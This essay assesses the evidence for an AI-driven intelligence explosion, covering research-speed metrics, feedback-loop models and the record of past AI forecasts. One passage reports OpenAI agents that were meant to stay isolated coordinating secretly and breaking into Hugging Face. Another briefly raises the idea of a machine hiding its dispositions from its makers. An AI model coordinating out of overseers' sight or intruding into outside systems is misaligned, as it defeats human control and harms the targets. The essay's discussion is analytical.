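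Nordhaus's model failed to describe the economy up to 2015, but this is little evidence against a singularity that begins later. Someone who expected AI to start automating research in the late 2020s would have predicted the same slow productivity growth in 2000–14 as a sceptic, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. Nordhaus's projected dates also assume that the shares will keep rising at a steady pace, whereas the hypothesis is that everything speeds up. Data from the next ten years would make the tests more informative, but a singularity that started inside a few companies could be well advanced before it showed up in national productivity.

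### A doubling of research speed

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a criterion that should give an earlier signal: a sustained doubling in the speed of AI research that is attributable to AI. Showing that AI caused the speedup is harder than showing that it lasted, because research also speeds up when companies hire people and buy chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites estimates that staff at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. The speed of research could therefore double without any help from AI, so applying the criterion requires an estimate of how fast the same people and chips would have made progress on their own.

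Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in its system card (a safety report) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. The company made this assessment itself and has mixed incentives, since a doubling might excite investors but also alarm regulators.

A doubling in the speed of research would be strong evidence that AI speeds up research, but weaker evidence of an intelligence explosion. An explosion requires repeated gains. If AI doubled the speed only once, progress would continue at twice the old rate.

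### What companies and evaluators measured in 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates each system's "time horizon". This is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon at first doubled roughly every seven months, but has doubled about every three months since 2024. It also reports tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long research projects by mid-2028.

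On this measure, METR listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May 2026, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. If the figure was 16 hours in March 2026 and doubled every three months, it would reach about 8,000 hours by mid-2028, or four years of full-time work. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach about 230 hours, or six weeks. METR needs longer tasks to find out which rate still holds. Even a faster rate would not show that AI was improving itself. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought Mythos might mark an acceleration, but called it a single data point that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain.

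Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is closer to the mechanism that Good described. It estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude carries out with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic produced these figures itself, using its own models to make the ratings.

Even if we take the 26 per cent figure at face value, a project would go only about 35 per cent faster if AI did that share of it instantly and the rest took as long as before. To double the speed this way, AI would have to do half the work. The actual speedup could be larger, because AI also helps people with the rest and the index may not weight tasks by how long they take. But this calculation explains how the index could rise so quickly without a sustained doubling.

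Other figures all suggest that AI increases output, but they vary widely in size. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code by May 2026. Cunningham and colleagues note that the amount of code each Anthropic engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In surveys, technical workers told METR that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while the system card for Claude Mythos Preview gave a gain of about four times. All of these figures are self-reported, and lines of code are a particularly poor measure, since a model may write ten lines where a person would write three.

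Harder tests provide less evidence that an intelligence explosion will come soon. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6, OpenAI's leading model, fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), interprets the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat.

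A flat score on long tasks counts against the claim that a self-improvement loop has already closed, but it can also hide progress. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If its reliability on each step rises from 30 to 50 per cent, its success rate on the whole task stays at or below 0.1 per cent. A further rise to 80 per cent takes it to 11 per cent. Someone who thinks a flat score is hiding this kind of progress should be able to show it by scoring the steps separately.

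### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop directly. In their model, better AI finds more efficient algorithms, and more efficient algorithms produce better AI. They ask whether this loop could make progress accelerate by itself, with no growth in staff or computing power. The answer depends on multiplying three quantities:

1. **The return to research.** This is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They take both to triple each year, so the return is 1.
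2. **The effect of AI on research.** This is how much more effective research becomes when AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.
3. **The effect of algorithms on AI.** On their scale, this is about 6.5.

Progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1, which requires a one-point improvement in AI to raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent (1 divided by 6.5). Cunningham and colleagues estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that the increase has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. This makes the product about 0.6 (6.5 times 0.09), too low for progress to accelerate by itself, although they think the percentage has been rising.

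Chan and colleagues cite this result and agree that AI has not yet reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. The 22 co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less, and ask what would happen once AI could do all AI research.

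Their answer depends on the return to research, which they call r. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, as with the exponent in the growth model. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. With their average values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and nothing else slows progress, progress is ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half.

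The evidence for r is thin. The 90 per cent range extends below 1 in two of the three areas, and as low as 0.38 in one. The estimates also come from years in which computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to better software may have come from more chips. But they mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, so the true value could be higher.

This uncertainty also affects the first calculation. If the return to research were 1.9 instead of 1, the 15 per cent threshold would fall to about 8 per cent, and the estimated 9 per cent would already exceed it. If the return were 0.8, the threshold would be 19 per cent. The two papers don't measure quite the same thing, because Cunningham and colleagues include computing power in research effort. A reasonable central estimate is therefore that the threshold hasn't been reached, but the data don't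 firmly rule out that it has.

Chan and colleagues conclude that there is a coherent path to an explosion "consistent with the existing evidence". That is a low standard, since slowing growth is consistent with much of the same evidence. Their discussion of experiments is more useful because it identifies a finding that would count strongly for or against an explosion. Researchers test new ideas on small models before training large ones. If larger models need proportionally larger experiments, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce an explosion, because computing power would limit research. If small experiments continue to predict what works at large scale, this obstacle mostly disappears.

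AI companies may already have a good deal of the relevant evidence. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what share of research spending goes on running AI systems. They would also like to know how fast algorithms are improving inside the companies and how many technical advances come from AI. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports on these measures. Without such reports, outsiders have to rely on what the companies choose to publish, which may be only the figures that suit them.

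Even a product clearly above 1 might not last. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level software that uses a chip at 50 per cent efficiency. AI might improve it very quickly, but only by a factor of two. They call such episodes "growth spurts", and forecasters relying on early measurements could easily mistake one for an explosion.

The relevant evidence also depends on the kind of growth. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for hyperbolic growth, which would reach infinity in a finite time, an endpoint nobody could observe. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), finds that such growth requires the time for one trip around the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. Observers could therefore track how long each generation of AI takes to produce the next. The largest training runs can take three months or more,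 and if they stay that long, hyperbolic growth is ruled out. Progress could still be faster than exponential, and fast enough to satisfy Chan and colleagues, although they note in a footnote that defining an explosion precisely enough to measure remains future work.

### Claims that it has already begun

The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that in 2026 Elon Musk and Sam Altman said the singularity had arrived, while Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said humanity was in its "foothills". Jensen Huang, who runs the chip-maker Nvidia, dismissed such talk as "made up".

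The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, replied that as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined the word. He therefore tried several definitions himself:

- **Technology grows beyond human control.** People can still switch AI off, he argues, and mostly don't because of greed.
- **Humans merge with AI.** This is Kurzweil's version, and it plainly hasn't happened.
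- **Nobody can see into the future any more.** Marcus doesn't think we have reached that point.
- **A machine far surpasses every human intellectually.** This is Good's version. Marcus lists ten things that AI as good as the best humans should be able to do, and counts at most two that it can.

One can dispute his answers, since "can still switch it off" might mean that somebody has the power to do so or that governments would manage it in practice, which is much less certain. But each definition gives people something to look for, unlike "the singularity is here". If the executives meant only that AI is improving quickly and already changing work, few people would disagree. If they meant Good's explosion, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) contradicts them, since it reports that people still choose the research goals and check the results. Without a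 definition, a speaker can claim that the explosion is happening and, when challenged, retreat to saying that AI is improving quickly.

The lack of a definition also makes dramatic events hard to interpret. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated on a makeshift message board, and agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Chan and colleagues cite this as an example of the danger of losing control. Marcus calls it a drill, because people at OpenAI launched the test and had left out the usual safeguards. The incident is good evidence that capable agents can slip past weak security, which matters for the probability of disaster if a singularity occurs. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI will improve itself at a rising pace.

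Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week, suggests that nobody may notice the moment we cross into a singularity. Someone falling into a large black hole passes the point of no return while everything around them still looks normal, and the same could be true of a singularity. If life would look the same just before and just after the crossing, then the fact that life looks normal has a likelihood ratio of one and supports neither Musk nor Marcus.

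Jack Clark, who co-wrote the September paper, had earlier made a much more useful claim. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gave a probability of at least 60 per cent that, by the end of 2028, AI research could proceed with no human involvement, using a system powerful enough that it "could plausibly" build its own successor. "Could plausibly" leaves some room for argument, but people can test this forecast as they have begun to test *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025. Suppose a sceptic gives the same event 5 per cent. If it happens, the result favours Clark by 12 to 1. If it doesn't, the result favours the sceptic by about 2.4 to 1 (0.95 divided by 0.4). Neither outcome would settle whether a singularity will follow, because a system that can build its successor might build one only slightly better.

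### Whether there must be a warning

Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people should not expect an agreed sign in time. He begins with a 1960s experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room while people filled in questionnaires. Three-quarters of those who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when sitting with two actors who ignored it. A fire alarm helps because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving.

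Yudkowsky thinks no result in AI will produce agreement that advanced AI is near. He expects each new achievement to seem impressive for a while, until people explain why it isn't real intelligence. Even the people closest to a breakthrough may not see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi thought a nuclear chain reaction was only a remote possibility, three years before he produced one. So the lack of agreement does not show that advanced AI is far away.

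The argument about agreement is sound. Hinton, Bengio and 20 others signed a paper urging governments to prepare, and Huang still dismissed the subject, so experts can evidently see the same evidence and disagree about whether to act on it. But the two inventions are selected cases. Insiders have also predicted breakthroughs that came decades later than they expected, and a fair test would include those predictions.

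The argument makes a singularity harder to refute in only one respect. If an agreed warning would rarely precede a singularity, its absence should hardly lower anyone's credence, as in the second row of the table of signs above, but it can't raise their credence either. The same is true of the idea that a dangerous machine would hide its dispositions until it was too late, an idea the philosopher John Danaher has criticised. Someone who expects good behaviour from both safe and dangerous machines learns nothing from seeing it.

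Yudkowsky's argument also doesn't excuse believers from naming other evidence. An explosion could arrive without public agreement, but it could hardly arrive without faster research, which people inside the companies can measure. If several generations of AI took over more and more of the research and progress still didn't speed up, this would count heavily against Good's mechanism. Dated forecasts can be tested even if Yudkowsky is right. If AI research still needs people at the end of 2028, the event that Clark thought likely will not have happened.

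## How past forecasts have turned out

Clark's deadline is still two years away, but many earlier forecasters chose dates that have passed. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. *Timeline of AI timelines*, a wiki, also lists Good's ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 forecast for 2010. All three were wrong, but people remember bold mistakes better than cautious ones, so a fair test needs a collection of forecasts that nobody selected for being wrong.

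### A database of predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analyses a collection of predictions about AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, researchers at the Singularity Institute, searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions, 95 of which were about when AI would arrive. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year for human-level AI. He used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and the 50 per cent year if a forecaster gave the year by which AI had a 50 per cent chance of arriving. Some forecasters gave dates only for AI slightly below or above human level, and he used those dates unchanged. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong acknowledges that the list includes his own 2007 forecast of AI in 2207, which he filed under non-experts and no longer stands by.

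These rules can distort what people meant. For example, "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" may be converted to dates fifty years apart. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, made a later version called the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It uses a different rule and removes duplicates, surveys and some entries collected in a biased way, leaving 65 predictions.

Armstrong and Sotala found that the predicted dates varied widely, and even experts often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was 16 to 25 years away, the range given in 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert ones. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that nobody could tell the experts' forecasts from those of non-experts, or from forecasts already known to be wrong.

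Armstrong and Sotala's (2012) comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016) discovered in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The column they had used recorded how each person arrived at a date, and its 62 "expert authority" entries seem to have been experts who gave no further reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

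Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation. The table combines his results with the median dates that AI Impacts calculated for predictions made since 2000:

| Group | Median date, predictions since 2000 | Share 10–25 years ahead | Share over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2030 | 47% | 20% |
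| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The groups' forecasts appear to differ, although the groups are small (only six futurists and six others since 2000). The difference doesn't show that the specialists knew more, because the field may select for optimists, since people who think AGI is close have more reason to work on it. Public statements probably select for optimists too, because people who don't expect AGI for a century have less reason to make one. AI Impacts found that dates in surveys were roughly a decade later than those in public statements by similar people, although the gap varied a good deal.

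People often take the cluster of AI forecasts at about twenty years ahead as proof that forecasters are fooling themselves. A twenty-year forecast lets a forecaster work on something important without the risk of being proved wrong before retirement. Forecasts made after 2000 also put AI about as far ahead as those made before.

It can, however, be rational to keep predicting that AI is the same number of years away. Suppose that AI has a 3 per cent chance of arriving in any year if it hasn't arrived already. The median wait is then about 23 years, even after two decades without AI. Someone who says "about twenty years" in 1970, 1990 and 2010 could be giving an honest estimate each time. This reasoning doesn't apply to dates derived from a growth curve. If a curve reaches the human level in 2010, the predicted wait should fall from twenty years in 1990 to ten in 2000. Forecasters who keep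 postponing the date were wrong about the curve or about what it measures.

### Dating the singularity within one's own lifetime

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk about colleagues who hoped to escape death by uploading their minds to computers. She had compared the dates they predicted for this with the years they would turn seventy, and the two matched. She didn't keep the data. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, revived the idea in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), naming it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. His "Maes-Garreau law" states that most favourable predictions about future technology fall just within the lifetime of the person making them.

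Kelly collected predictions of the singularity and found that about half of the forecasters expected it within their lifetimes, assuming they lived to 100. This is a much weaker pattern than Maes reported. A 40-year-old forecaster would count toward that half by naming any date in the next 60 years, whether or not she was thinking about her own death.

Armstrong and Sotala had enough information to test the stricter version on 55 predictions. They subtracted each forecaster's expected year of death from the predicted date of AI, so a prediction that matched the law exactly would score zero. Only 12 of the 55, or 22 per cent, were within five years of zero. If the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years before and after each forecaster's expected death, about 18 per cent would have been in that range.

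Under the Maes-Garreau law, people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. A 60-year-old who expects to live to 80 and predicts AI in twenty years fits the law, but also fits the general habit of saying "twenty years". Comparing forecasters of different ages is a better test, because a 30-year-old who followed the law would predict AI in about fifty years. AI Impacts found almost no correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait (−0.017). A strong Maes-Garreau effect would have made the correlation clearly negative.

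AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* notes that the database covers human-level AI, which wouldn't by itself save anyone from dying. The law might still hold for uploading or the singularity, where the forecaster's life could depend on the date. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, so he passes Kelly's test but not Maes's. To detect wishful thinking more generally, AI Impacts suggests checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. Even a clear correlation would only weaken the forecasters' testimony, since people can have good evidence for something they want to be true.

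### Kurzweil's marks

Kurzweil deserves credit for making so many predictions that other people can check. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009 and in 2019, and several people have graded it, with very different results:

| Who graded | Predictions graded | Share judged correct or nearly so |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count for 2009 | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, later count | 147 | 86% |
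| Nine volunteers, for 2009 | 172 | 42% |
| A second group of volunteers, for 2009 | 172 | 30% |
| 34 volunteers, for 2019 | 105 | 24% |

The 2009 results come from *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) and count the verdicts of nine volunteers, who graded predictions on a five-point scale from true to false. Some volunteers graded many more predictions than others, but giving each volunteer equal weight made very little difference. The 2019 figure combines the 12 per cent of predictions listed as true in Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* with another 12 per cent classed as weakly true. More than half of the 2019 predictions were plainly false, including several about virtual reality.

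Kurzweil's leniency about dates explains only a little of the gap between his score and the volunteers'. In his first count, he classed 89 of the 108 predictions as entirely correct by the end of 2009 and another 13 as "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. Counting only the 89, his score is still 82 per cent, about twice what the nine volunteers gave him.

When a prediction is false on one reading and trivial on another, a critic and an admirer can each give it the mark they expected to give. *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, by the science journalist John Rennie in IEEE Spectrum, starts from a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010. Taken literally, this is false. If it only means that small devices would do much of what computers do, it came true, but it was already true when he said it, since people were carrying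 BlackBerrys.

Words such as "common" cause the same problem. Kurzweil had written that translation software would be commonly used on phone calls, and he defended this by citing apps that appeared at the end of 2009. He also defended a prediction about displays built into eyeglasses by arguing that he had never said they would be common. The graders disagreed about a fact as well as a word in the case of three-dimensional chips. Kurzweil claimed that many if not most chips being made were three-dimensional, but a 2008 market survey expected such chips to reach only about a quarter of the memory market by 2015, and 6 per cent of the rest.

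A forecaster's score also depends on how the predictions are counted. Kurzweil's book predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true. A grader who treats the sentence as one prediction might mark it wrong, but splitting it gives Kurzweil one mark out of two, for saying that local roads would mostly stay as they were. Kurzweil defended his record category by category in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), but careful grading can't fix a score when nobody agreed beforehand on what to count.

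The percentage is also hard to interpret without some idea of how hard the predictions were. Luu, in *futurist predictions*, gives the economist Bryan Caplan a perfect score, but explains that he mostly made very conservative predictions and took the other side of bad bets. Armstrong thinks that even 30 per cent is much better than chance for predictions as specific as Kurzweil's, and calls Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who is very poor at assessing himself. That seems about right, though nobody has measured how well an informed rival's predictions from 1999 would have scored.

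These marks can't yet show how to correct Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, 2045. If his predictions come true ten years late, the date becomes 2055, but if they take twice as long as he expects, the forty years from his 2005 book become eighty and the date becomes 2085. The record may not apply to AI at all. One reader of Armstrong's results thought that Kurzweil had mainly overestimated changes in hardware and biology and had done much better on software. His forecast that a computer will pass for human in conversation by 2029, on which he has a $20,000 bet, looked rash to many researchers in 2010 but no longer does.

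### Vinge's window and the AI 2027 scenario

Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, but almost every sceptic expected that too, so this is little evidence that he forecast well. He also began his 1993 essay by saying that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That deadline passed in 2023 without an agreed example, although an admirer could argue that the means already existed and only more chips were needed.

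The upper limit of his range has not yet been tested. Suppose "surprised" meant a 5 per cent chance at each end, with the other 90 per cent spread evenly from 2005 to 2030. If nothing has arrived by the end of 2026, the four remaining years account for about 14 per cent of his original probability, and later or never for 5 per cent. He should then still give about a 73 per cent chance to an arrival by 2030. No arrival by the end of 2030 would therefore count much more heavily against his forecast than no arrival by the end of 2026.

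In a 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (who died in 2024) described the Singularity as plausible "in the fairly near future" and then considered a future without one.

*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it gives dates and figures for events only months apart. In early 2026, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write it, graded its predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had been running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event that the scenario puts two years after its publication in April 2025 would take about three years and arrive in the spring of 2028. Like Kurzweil, they were grading their own predictions, but they gave themselves a disappointing grade. A scenario with the wrong dates could still be right about what happens, unless the delay comes from an obstacle that it left out.

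### How sceptics have done

For decades the sceptics were better forecasters than the enthusiasts. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five well-known cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's attack on the field. The Dartmouth organisers hoped that a small group could make a significant advance in one summer. Dreyfus argued in 1965 that early successes would not lead to general intelligence. By 1985, the year by which Herbert Simon had predicted that machines could do any work a person can do, the evidence clearly favoured Dreyfus.

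The scepticism continued in 2009, when a panel of experts convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reviewed the idea of an intelligence explosion. Yampolskiy (2021) reports in *AI Risk Skepticism* that the panel was "overall skeptical of the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors". It doubted the prospect of an explosion, a coming singularity or a large-scale loss of control.

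None of this has been refuted, but that is partly because the panel's conclusion, as Yampolskiy quotes it, has no dates or probabilities. The panel's doubts are as hard to grade as Kurzweil's prediction that computers would disappear. As of 2026, no intelligence explosion has occurred, but Hinton, Bengio and leading company researchers now treat one as a real possibility. OpenAI's agents escaped their makers' control when they broke into Hugging Face, but whether that was "large-scale" depends on who is judging.

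More specific doubts have done badly since about 2019. Pinker doubted that larger models would outgrow GPT-3's mistakes, and he raised a similar doubt in 2023. According to Alexander, Pinker noted that models at the time could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. Alexander chose these examples to win an argument, and Pinker's words are consistent with steady improvement. But a reader who took the mistakes as a sign of where progress would stop would have been badly misled.

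Like Pinker, both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress in the 2022 persuasion tournament. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. But an expert who underestimates AI's test scores could still be right that AI will take a long time to transform the economy, or that it won't cause human extinction.

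The errors therefore changed direction, from too early in the 1960s to too late in the 2020s. Someone who learned from Armstrong and Sotala's database in 2012 that AI forecasts come too early, and added twenty years to every date, would have corrected the earlier errors but made the later ones worse. The AGI researchers and futurists in the table looked like the least reliable groups in 2012, but their median dates of 2033 and 2030 no longer seem especially early.

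Rodney Brooks, a sceptic and roboticist who used to run MIT's AI laboratory, has made his forecasts easier to check. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, running to 2050. A year later, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01*, Brooks (2019) graded them for the first time and promised to do so every year. Like Kurzweil, he grades his own predictions, but readers can compare each year's grades with what he wrote in 2018.

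Counting correct answers tends to make sceptics look more reliable than they are. Suppose someone said in 1965, 1985 and 2005 that human-level AI would not arrive in the next twenty years. She would have been right each time. If she said it again in 2025 and AI arrived in 2035, she would have been right 75 per cent of the time but wrong the one time it mattered. Believers have the opposite problem, since they can be wrong three times and then right about the event they had been warning people to prepare for. Asking both sides for probabilities would help. A sceptic who gave AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each twenty-year period would score much better when it arrived than one who gave it 0.1 per cent, and would have deserved more trust all along.

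### Whether failed predictions of doom are reassuring

Many people dismiss warnings about AI because earlier warnings about technology came to nothing:

1. People have often predicted that technology would soon destroy civilisation.
2. Civilisation is still here.
3. The prediction about AI is of the same kind.
4. So it will probably fail too.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a 2026 magazine essay, gives a detailed history of apocalyptic fears, including nuclear war, pollution, exhausted resources, overpopulation and global warming. It remarks that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". It traces such fears to the aftermath of the First World War. Victorian intellectuals had worried that Britain's coal would run out, but the public took little notice. After 1918, nearly every commentator feared that the next war's weapons would destroy civilisation.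 Some foresaw the bombing of cities but greatly overestimated what it would achieve.

Palladium also says that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately from the pattern. The pattern is a good reason to distrust a warning that rests mainly on how many people are worried, since worry has been common for a century whether or not the danger was real. It is a weaker reason to reject a particular argument about self-improving machines, because that argument has little in common with one about coal.

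A failed warning is stronger evidence against a high estimate of risk than against a low one. If five predicted disasters were independent and each had a 90 per cent chance of happening, the chance of escaping all five was 1 in 100,000. If each had a 20 per cent chance, the chance of escape was 33 per cent, and if each had a 1 per cent chance, it was 95 per cent. If none of the five happened, that record is strong evidence against near-certain disaster, but it favours a risk of 1 per cent over a risk of 20 per cent by less than three to one.

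Some of the five forecasts have not failed yet. If nuclear war had a 1 per cent chance of breaking out each year, there would be about a 45 per cent chance of getting through eighty years without one. Someone who warned of that risk in 1946 would not have been wrong, even if no war followed, and the risk would be no smaller next year.

A more radical reply is that this argument has the same flaw as the collider's first safety argument. Only survivors can look back on past predictions of extinction, so every prediction they find will have been a false alarm, however dangerous the past was.

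This reply applies only to warnings of extinction. Most of the warnings were about famine, war or collapse, which would have left plenty of people to record them, so the fact that these disasters didn't happen is ordinary evidence. Even for extinction, people disagree about whether survival is evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad and finds that every marksman has missed. The prisoner couldn't have lived to observe anything else, but he would still be right to suspect that they had meant to miss. Similarly, long survival may be some evidence that the dangers were small. Readers who accept this argument can use the figures for the five warnings as they stand. Others should remove extinction from the list and use only the lesser disasters.

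The other common reply is that people prevented some predicted disasters by acting on the warnings. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to restrict them, and production fell steeply. Counting the ozone warning as a false alarm misunderstands what happened and teaches the wrong lesson about whether to heed the next warning.

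When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the forecaster can always claim that the warning prevented it, so that claim needs checking. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s regardless of any emergency programmes. Better crops did help to prevent famine, but he had said that nothing could, so their success counts against his forecast. According to Palladium, the fear between 1918 and 1939 that another war would end civilisation helped to produce the League of Nations and a treaty limiting warships. These measures did not prevent the Second World War, but civilisation survived it.

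The ozone warning can be assessed in hindsight because chemists had identified a cause, governments removed most of it, and scientists could measure the gases in the air afterwards. People who warn about AI could meet the same standard by saying in advance which measures would lower the risk, and by how much. If governments then adopted the measures and nothing went wrong, researchers would have some way to ask whether the warning had been useful or mistaken.

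## Whether belief in the singularity works like a religion

When forecasters miss their dates and go on forecasting, critics often say that they have joined a religion. Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross called a 2012 comic novel about the singularity *The Rapture of the Nerds*, after the moment when some Christians expect Christ to carry the faithful up to heaven. People who make this comparison may have any of four charges in mind:

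- The content resembles religion, with its immortality, last day and all-knowing being.
- The idea descends from religious thought.
- The believers' community functions like a church.
- Believers shield the idea from evidence.

Only shielding bears directly on whether a person is justified in believing the forecast, because justification depends on how she treats the evidence. The other charges could all be true of a well-supported forecast. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a "primeval atom". Some astronomers were suspicious because the idea resembled the creation in Genesis and came from a priest. In 1965 radio astronomers reported faint radiation from all over the sky, which Lemaître's theory could explain far better than its main rival could. Anyone who had rejected the theory because of its author's religion would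 have committed the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its origin instead of the evidence for it.

The origin of a belief matters more when the main evidence for a claim is that other people believe it. If an expert would expect a singularity whatever the evidence showed, her opinion is not evidence for one. A close community can also make a few opinions look like many. Suppose ten people reach the same view independently, and each opinion has a likelihood ratio of 2. Together, their opinions have a ratio of about 1,000. If nine of them got the view from the tenth, the combined ratio is only 2. Many experts in the 2022 persuasion tournament had attended effective altruism meetups, so their forecasts were probably not independent. That is a reason to give their opinions less weight, but not a reason to discount measurements of how fast AI research is progressing.

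Some effective altruists recognise that their movement resembles a church. Many members pledge part of their income, follow special diets, attend large gatherings and study texts by a few leading figures. These practices do not show that their beliefs are false, since political parties also have gatherings and key texts, and their members can be right about the economy.

The resemblance in content is a reason for caution, since so many predictions of the end have failed. A commenter on *The AI Messiah*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, accepts this low base rate but still finds the arguments about AI risk persuasive. The commenter also observes that people who have heard many convincing arguments turn out to be wrong learn to stop treating "convincing" as evidence. This is often wise, but taken too far it would stop anyone from learning anything by reasoning. An apocalyptic streak also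 doesn't show that a concern is unfounded, since environmentalism has one and the planet is still getting warmer.

Some religious people welcome the comparison. Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon who hopes that technology will transform humanity, agrees in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology* (Cannon, 2011) that the singularity is not a religion but finds it compatible with religious views. A substantial majority of Americans hold religious views about the future (Cole-Turner, 2012), so they can easily find similarities between religion and almost any forecast of a radically different world.

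### Geraci's "apocalyptic AI"

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci has made a detailed case that the idea has religious ancestors. Geraci and Robinson explain that he worked directly from apocalyptic texts and the scholarship on them. The texts include Revelation, Paul's first letter to the Corinthians, and two Jewish works, 2 Baruch and 4 Ezra, written after the Romans destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem. He set them beside the popular science books of Kurzweil and Moravec, and found that the stories have much the same structure:

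| | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil powers rule and the righteous suffer | Biological bodies limit the mind and then die |
| What replaces it | A heavenly kingdom | A universe full of machine intelligence |
| What happens to people | They rise in new, purified bodies | They move their minds into machines |
| What brings it about | God | Evolution and technical progress |

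The comparison is convincing for the two writers he chose, who both promise a way to escape death. It fits Good less well, since he describes machines designing machines, which involves no resurrection and might end in human extinction. Similar stories can also have separate origins. A religion and a technology company might each offer immortality because most people fear death.

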